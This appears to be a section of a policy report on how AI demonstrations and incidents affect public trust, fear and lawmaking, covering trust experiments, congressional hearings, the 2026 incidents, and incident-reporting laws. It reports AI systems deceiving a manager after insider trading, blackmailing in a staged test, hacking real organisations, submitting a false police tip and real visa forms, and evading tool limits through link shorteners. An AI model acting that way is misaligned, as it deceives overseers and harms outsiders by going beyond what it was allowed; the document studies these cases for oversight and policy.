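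*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured how much people's beliefs about an AI carry over from one task to another. In the preregistered experiment, 240 people used a simulated AI for checking grammar, planning travel and answering questions about pictures. When someone's estimate of the AI's accuracy at the end of one task was 10 points higher, their first estimate for the next task was 3 to 4 points higher. Within a task, people changed their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as much as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence. This suggests that one failure rarely overturns an opinion. But these people each received regular feedback on 30 ordinary decisions, which is very different from reading one memorable story about an AI failure.

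### Failing at something easy

Many of the most popular agent failures involve tasks that most people find trivial. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) studies what people infer from such failures and argues that they judge an AI with the same mental model they use for other people. In this model, each person has some level of ability, each task has some level of difficulty, and more able people do better at every task. Failing an easy task is therefore strong evidence of low ability, and succeeding at a hard one is strong evidence of high ability.

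This works reasonably well for schoolchildren taking a maths test. It goes wrong with AI because people also assume that tasks they find hard are hard for the machine. In the model, the difficulty that a person imagines an AI faces is

*d* = *λh* + (1 − *λ*)*a*,

where *h* is the task's difficulty for humans, *a* is its real difficulty for the AI, and *λ* runs from 0, for someone who judges the AI on its own terms, to 1, for someone who treats it exactly like a person. Dreyfuss and Raux call this human projection, which is a different idea from Pinch's projection from test to use.

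The café's eggs can illustrate the effect with some invented numbers. Suppose a viewer thinks the agent is equally likely to be capable or weak, and assumes these failure rates:

| Task | Capable agent fails | Weak agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering only food that the kitchen can cook | 2% | 20% |
| Writing a difficult piece of software | 20% | 70% |

Before hearing about the eggs, the viewer expects the agent to succeed at the software task 55% of the time. A weak agent is ten times as likely as a capable one to make the egg mistake, so the viewer becomes 91% sure the agent is weak and expects it to succeed only 35% of the time. This is a larger drop than if the viewer had watched the agent fail at another equally difficult software task, which would have lowered the estimate only to 41%.

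The viewer's arithmetic is correct, but the assumed failure rates may be wrong. If agents that write excellent software order useless eggs just as often as agents that write bad software, the order is not evidence about programming skill, and the estimate should stay at 55%. The viewer would then underrate the agent as a programmer, though not as a café manager.

Dreyfuss and Raux compared people's predictions of ChatGPT's performance with its actual performance on 414 maths problems from an international school test. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems, compared with 67% for the average person. The researchers asked 911 participants to predict ChatGPT's performance and 222 to predict a random person's. For every 10-point rise in the share of people who got a problem wrong, predicted success fell by 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT, although ChatGPT's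 actual success rate hardly changed. Participants also lowered their estimates more after ChatGPT failed a problem that people find easy than after it failed one that people find hard.

That version of ChatGPT is long out of date, and the pattern of its mistakes may not apply to current models. The finding about people could still hold, though it is less certain that they carry such judgements from catering to programming. The paper cites another study in which people generalised an AI's performance from maths to physics but not to literature.

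A second experiment tested whether experience corrects the problem. Participants made 60 choices between a human and an AI, learning each time whether their choice had succeeded. The best policy was to choose the human for easy problems, where people did better, and the AI for hard ones. When the AI had a name and a chatty manner, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for every problem, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". The groups had only 59 and 58 people, so the true difference could be quite small or over 30 percentage points. Still, the names Claudius, Luna and Mona may encourage audiences to judge these agents as they would a human shopkeeper.

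Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment that comes closer to a published agent failure, because it used real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Dewey sometimes answers the wrong question. The researchers collected pairs of answers that parents had rated equally useless but not equally reasonable. For instance, a chatbot asked which car seat to buy might understandably misread the question and explain where in the car to install one, or it might recommend baby food. The 454 parents who saw the less reasonable mistakes lost 75% more trust than the 451 who saw the more reasonable ones. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who saw the less reasonable mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of the other group. Fewer also went on to use the chatbot (1.3% compared with 3.3%), but those percentages represent only about 6 and 15 people.

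In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 Americans saw an AI tool make ten diagrams, with one, three or five errors on either the simplest or the most complex ones. They then bid for the chance to use the tool, which would earn them 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Errors on easy diagrams lowered bids by only about a cent more than errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But errors on easy diagrams did lower people's general expectations of AI slightly more.

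The bids also suggest that people reacted too little to the number of errors. A tool that succeeds 90% of the time is worth 45 cents per attempt on average, and one that succeeds half the time is worth 25 cents. The difference is 20 cents, but the bids fell by only 6 cents. The comparison is rough, because participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves and may have doubted their skill.

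Anthis and colleagues showed participants a summary of all ten results, whereas the parents in the Dewey experiment saw only mistakes. Seeing the complete count may have made the strangeness of each error matter less. That cannot be the full explanation, because people in the 60-choice experiment had plenty of results and many still chose badly. But publishing the full record of a trial might reduce the effect of its funniest failure, and researchers could easily test this.

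### Warnings and the fear of serious harm

Experiments on fear mostly use warnings about AI in general. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, run between February and June 2024. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias, read about AI's benefits, or read nothing. The headlines about the threat to humanity strengthened the belief that AI could cause a catastrophe. The increase was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. These headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which participants rated as more likely than catastrophe throughout.

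The question behind those figures asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi recognised that this mixes two beliefs. A person could come to think that AI is powerful enough to cause a disaster without thinking that it will.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 815 Americans before and after they read several pages about AI. The 97 who read articles about its dangers changed their views substantially. The other 718 read neutral explanations, and describing AI in human terms made little difference to their views. Summerfield and colleagues have complained that words such as "willing" exaggerate what a model does. Reading such words once may matter less than the critics fear, but the experiment used explanations of chatbots and recommendation systems, not a story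 about blackmail.

Greater fear of catastrophe does not necessarily increase political support. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk had the least. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 41% of employed Americans were somewhat or very worried that AI would cost them their job or some of their hours. A café with an AI manager may therefore affect people more by raising concerns about work than by raising fears of dangerous machines.

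Support for controls on AI is already high, so a demonstration has little room to increase it. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026, found that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems and 56% were more concerned than excited about AI. The institute campaigns on the issue and made people choose between two options, so the figures probably overstate how firmly respondents hold these views. Support can also fall. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), a study of 2,142 Americans, found that giving some participants a positive account of AI's environmental effects reduced their support for regulation.

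Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) comes closest to testing the effect of a real incident. It describes focus groups in which conservatives and liberals reacted to a script in favour of AI safety rules. In late July, the script cited warnings about catastrophic risk from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which conservatives found unconvincing. In August, it instead described how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports "a sizable persuasive effect" and says that future dangers no longer seemed implausible.

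This is useful evidence that a real event can persuade people whom expert opinion does not. But participants were not randomly assigned to the two scripts, the August version differed in other ways too, and Engagious gives no figure for the effect. It also found in the first round that people supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so the incident may have changed their fears more than their support for the policies.

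### What researchers have measured for real trials

| Outcome | Evidence from stories and simulations | Evidence from real systems or events |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in a product | Bets, bids and ratings, in many experiments | Dewey's mistakes; yearly surveys on riding in self-driving cars |
| Belief about capability | Spread of failures to other algorithms | Predictions of ChatGPT's maths |
| Fear of serious harm | Headlines and articles about catastrophe | Focus groups on the Hugging Face incident |

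None of the entries on the right concerns an AI-run shop, the AI Village, Moltbook or the blackmail scenario. The surveys on self-driving cars had no comparison group. The first column also lacks a direct test of whether people become less afraid of AI after seeing an agent fail at something simple. Kokotajlo feared this reaction because the Village's agents might seem too adorable.

Little is known about how long these changes last. Most of the experiments measured beliefs within minutes of people reading about a failure, and none seems to have included a follow-up with the same people weeks later. *Safety Nudges* (2026) followed chatbot users for two weeks and showed them warnings about risks in the second week. They became more sceptical of individual answers, but their overall trust in chatbots changed less clearly. Some relied on the warnings to flag problems, so an answer without a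 warning could seem more trustworthy. Regular reports of agent failures might reassure people in the same way, by suggesting that someone is watching for problems.

In a better study, researchers could show one group the usual story about the café, a second group the same story with the full record of the agent's orders, and a third group nothing. They could ask all three groups how much they trust AI agents, how capable they think the agents are, and how much they fear them, then ask again a month later. Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 400 people per group. At $3 per person, the first round would cost $3,600.

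## How legislators and regulators have used demonstrations

Legislators and regulators hold hearings, write letters and publish rules, so they leave more of a record of how a demonstration affected them than most viewers, who leave none. Officials may not believe what they say in public, but their statements show how far a demonstration reached. Officials only watched some demonstrations, but they cited others as a reason for concern, and a few events led to government action that named them.

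| Event | Staged? | Furthest documented step |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned voice at a Senate hearing, May 2023 | Yes | Shown to officials |
| Simulated insider trading at a British summit, November 2023 | Yes | Shown to officials |
| Comparison of two chatbots at a House hearing, June 2025 | Yes | Shown by an official who was promoting a bill |
| Anthropic's blackmail scenario, 2025 | Yes | Cited by officials |
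| Claude's hacking of three organisations, disclosed July 2026 | No | Cited by officials |
| Claude's actions on government websites, disclosed October 2026 | No | Followed by a White House directive that named Anthropic |

### Demonstrations made for officials

On 16 May 2023 Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a hearing on AI with a recording of what sounded like his own voice. Software had cloned the voice from his Senate speeches, and ChatGPT had written the words. Blumenthal then pointed out that the same tools could have produced an endorsement of Vladimir Putin. This was a demonstration in Collins's sense, since Blumenthal knew what the audience would hear. It was good evidence that somebody could fake a senator's voice, but not of how often people would do it or how many listeners they would fool.

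That September, Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley proposed a framework for AI law that included labels for deepfakes, but Congress did not enact it. Regulators made a binding decision on cloned voices after a real case. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls that imitated President Biden's voice, and within three weeks the Federal Communications Commission ruled that existing limits on automated calls covered AI-generated voices. The commission had opened an inquiry into AI and unwanted calls the previous November, so the calls may only have sped up the ruling.

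At the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the safety group Apollo Research showed OpenAI's GPT-4 acting as a trader for an invented firm. The model was under pressure to make money and received a tip about a merger. It had been warned against insider trading but traded on the tip anyway, then gave its manager a different reason for the trade. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, told the BBC that his team had to search a little for such a scenario, which he found slightly reassuring.

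The demonstration cannot explain the summit's main results. The participating governments published their joint declaration on the first day, and the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had announced Britain's AI Safety Institute a week earlier. The demonstration may have influenced the institute's later work, but by 2025 some of its researchers were comparing studies of this kind to the ape-language experiments.

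Zvi Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions* describes a June 2025 House committee hearing on competition with China. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi showed Claude refusing to write a blog post that promoted eating disorders, and the Chinese model DeepSeek agreeing to write it. Jack Clark of Anthropic, a witness, agreed that DeepSeek's lack of safeguards was unacceptable. Krishnamoorthi then promoted his bill to keep DeepSeek out of government, but he justified it by saying that DeepSeek stores data on Chinese servers, which the comparison had not tested. He also played a clip of a "rogue AI army" that he said came from *The Matrix*, though Mowshowitz says it did not.

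### Two officials on the blackmail result

Clark brought up the blackmail findings in his opening statement at the same hearing. Representative Neal Dunn later asked whether he should worry about an AI using his bank information against him. Clark said no, because Anthropic publishes such research, and he called for more of it. Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt "a lot better."

Mowshowitz noticed that Clark had not explained why Dunn need not worry. Clark could have said that the scenario was staged and that Anthropic knew of no real case. Mowshowitz quotes a summary that places the blackmail in "a test scenario", but neither the summary nor his own notes record Dunn telling the room that the engineer was fictional. Dunn's question applied the test directly to his own life, much as the headline claiming that an AI would probably blackmail readers applied it to theirs.

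David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, objected mainly to how the test was staged. In Fox Business' *Expert rips 'irresponsible' AI study over blackmail scenarios*, he says the researchers revised their prompt more than 200 times to get a "headline-grabbing result", and that blackmail was "really the only logical result" of their set-up. He adds that nobody had seen such behaviour outside a test in the year since.

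The published rates describe only the version the researchers kept, which is a good reason not to treat them as typical. But the revisions do not refute the claim that the models can blackmail someone. Blackmail was also not the only logical result, since even Claude Opus 4 did not choose it in every run. Sacks's point about real cases is stronger, although an agent has publicly attacked a volunteer programmer to make him reverse a decision.

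The businesswoman Betsy Atkins had highlighted the study on the same programme, which also aired an account that dismissed the result. She exaggerated the result by saying that every model had "burrowed into systems they were not authorized to get access to". The models found the affair in emails they had permission to read.

### The hacking incidents of July 2026

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had hacked three real organisations during security tests. A misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the test environment connected to the internet, although the models had been told it was not. Twenty-two House Democrats wrote to Anthropic on 10 August (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026).

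In their letter, the members asked much better questions than Dunn had. They requested the logs, prompts, scoring rules and the models' written reasoning. They also asked how many times in the past year a model had acted outside its authorised environment, and how many of those events Anthropic had disclosed. Anthropic had attributed the hacking to the models' false belief that the internet was simulated, and the members asked whether it had tested this explanation other than by reading what the models wrote.

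Answers to these questions would have let outsiders check the company's explanation, but individual members of Congress cannot force a company to respond. The members complained in a follow-up letter from Casar's office about the company's "unwillingness to provide Members of Congress with the information we requested". Representative Lori Trahan used the July incidents to argue for her FRONTIER Act, which would let the Commerce Department halt a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". "We can't run AI safety on the honor system," she wrote, according to CFO Dive.

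The Trump administration had said very little publicly about the incidents by then, according to The Star's *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026). The president complained that lawmakers wanted to regulate the industry "out of business".

### Visa forms and a false murder tip

The administration reacted very differently when Claude's mistakes involved government websites. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of behaviour. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on its web tool. The company said the known cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less serious than the hacking it had disclosed earlier.

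Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes the best-known case. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. According to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the model submitted a tip claiming to recall "someone matching the description in the area" and left the name and contact fields blank. The tip was classed as spam in the site's records and never reached investigators.

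Anthropic had created the conditions for this failure, though nobody staged it. An agent that performs made-up tasks on random live pages is likely to reach a form that matters to somebody. The tip was false, and a person who sent it would be lying, but the model may have been filling in the form with sample text. Its reasoning from the time would help show whether it understood that police might read the tip.

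A second case involved the State Department. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a model that was meant to complete a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form online and used it to submit 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. Anthropic did not name the organisations involved in its report, partly at their request. The number of applications became public because a department official gave it to Axios.

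The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded the same day. Its statement named Anthropic and told all AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The task force said this was "not optional" but did not specify any penalty. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the directive a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. Within about a week, the task force had asked a Pentagon official to design a reporting process, and three federal agencies had published voluntary guidance on incidents during training and testing.

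The link between the failure and the government's action is unusually clear because the statement cites Anthropic's disclosure as the reason. But pressure had been building since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Another OpenAI agent had breached an Australian government health portal, and the leading companies had signed an agreement with the White House in late September. Without that disclosure, the task force might still have issued a similar directive after the next incident.

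Anthropic notified Philadelphia's police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip, and the police criticised the delay. Most of the delay occurred because Anthropic did not notice what the model had done until late September.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects strangers much as Willison's proposed approval rule would have protected the café's suppliers. It has a similar drawback, because a model that sees only copies of websites may behave differently on real ones, especially if it recognises the copies. A copy is still clearly the better choice for a form that goes to the police.

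### What companies have to report

The reporting laws cover very few of these failures.

| Rules | What companies must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Essentially the same | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | "Serious incidents" | Without undue delay |

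California's statute defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury, one from the theft or misuse of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the other from loss of control of a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Such deception does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

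Anthropic would therefore not have to report a result like the blackmail scenario. The exemption makes sense, because a company that had to report every failure it deliberately provoked would have a reason to run fewer tests. It is also fairly narrow, since a company might still have to report a model that unexpectedly deceived it during a test of something else, if the deception showed a large enough risk.

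The visa applications and the false tip would not qualify, because they injured nobody and were far from catastrophic. The losses in the newsroom and the San Francisco shop would not qualify either. These laws also apply to developers of the most advanced models, whereas Andon Labs runs other companies' models. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, conclude that no escape by an AI agent so far has clearly met the states' definition. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that, according to California officials, even the Hugging Face break-in did not meet it.

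European law is less clear. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. But Fischer and Presta note that the act's definition may not cover the incident, because it caused no death, serious damage or other listed harm. The European Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches, but it is not binding.

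The voluntary federal guidance fits unstaged failures in trials much better. As Hoefer explains, it defines a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's safeguards, whether or not outsiders are affected. It also covers near misses. The visa applications probably qualify. The police tip is less certain to, because the agent had instructions to carry out tasks on live pages. The newsroom giveaway would not qualify, because the guidance excludes cases where someone deliberately misdirects the agent.

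GovAI recommends making companies report near misses and failures during training, evaluation and internal use. That would cover most of what Anthropic disclosed in October. But a deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would not have helped Philadelphia's police much, because the tip went unnoticed for more than two months. Companies would also need to search their logs regularly. Hoefer adds that a candid report can help a plaintiff or prosecutor, which gives companies a reason to write vague ones. GovAI proposes testing legal protection for companies that report early.

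### Trials in the OECD's incident counts

The OECD's incident monitor lists both the Stockholm café and the dismissal in San Francisco. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that software collects clusters of news articles and language models classify them. An incident must have caused harm, such as an injury, a violation of labour rights or damage to property, while a hazard could plausibly cause such harm. The OECD does not independently verify the news reports.

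The OECD's entry on the café, *AI-Managed Café in Stockholm Raises Labor and Ethical Concerns*, contradicts itself. Its AI-generated summary states that "no direct harm has yet occurred", which would make the café a hazard. The explanation underneath, also AI-generated, classifies it as an incident because the café had already violated labour rights, and mentions the staff's right to disconnect.

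The OECD counts *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* as an incident because the shop lost money, not because an employee lost a job. This is like counting a crash test as a car accident, since Andon had chosen to risk that money to see what an agent would do with it.

Such entries barely affect the total. The monitor listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards in early December 2026, so even fifty entries about organised trials would make up only a quarter of one per cent. They could matter much more in counts of a small category, such as harm by AI managers. The monitor is also likely to count articles published more than four days after an event as a separate event, so a trial covered for months may appear several times. An ordinary shop that lost money with the same software without publicity would probably not appear.

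The OECD accurately describes its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* as an "automated media discourse monitor", and policymakers should read its totals as a measure of news coverage. If the monitor labelled organised trials, policymakers could exclude those trials from the totals. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that incident databases usually lack sensitive records such as an agent's reasoning, so the label would not show why an agent failed.

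### Vivid demonstrations and official attention

Supporters of vivid demonstrations can point to the hearing in June 2025. The summary that Mowshowitz quotes called it the most serious discussion Congress had ever held about AI that could match human abilities, although the hearing was officially about China. The blackmail result gave Dunn something concrete to ask about, whereas few members of Congress would have read the 120-page system card. Blumenthal used his recording to make his point before any witness had spoken.

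The same hearing also supports the critics. Krishnamoorthi's film clip was a poor guide to what AI can do, and his comparison of chatbots did not support his stated reason for banning one of them. Sacks could dismiss a study with real counts and control runs by describing how the researchers had built the scenario. When officials learn only from a critic how a demonstration was staged, they may reasonably wonder what else the presenters left out.

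Critics also worry that officials will concentrate on whatever films well, which the events of 2026 only partly support. The administration said little in public about models hacking three organisations, but acted within hours when a model filled in visa forms, an incident that was much less dramatic to watch and that Anthropic considered far less serious. It probably mattered more that the government was among the victims. The comic trials have also reached people who work in government technology through Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop*, which described the café's missing cinnamon buns but did not report any official's reaction.

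Demonstrators could keep most of the benefits and avoid many of the drawbacks by showing officials the experimental record along with the dramatic scene. For the blackmail scenario, that would mean showing the full prompt, the discarded versions, the control runs and each model's rate of blackmail. The House Democrats' letter of August 2026 asked for much of the same information about the hacking incidents, so at least some legislators want it.
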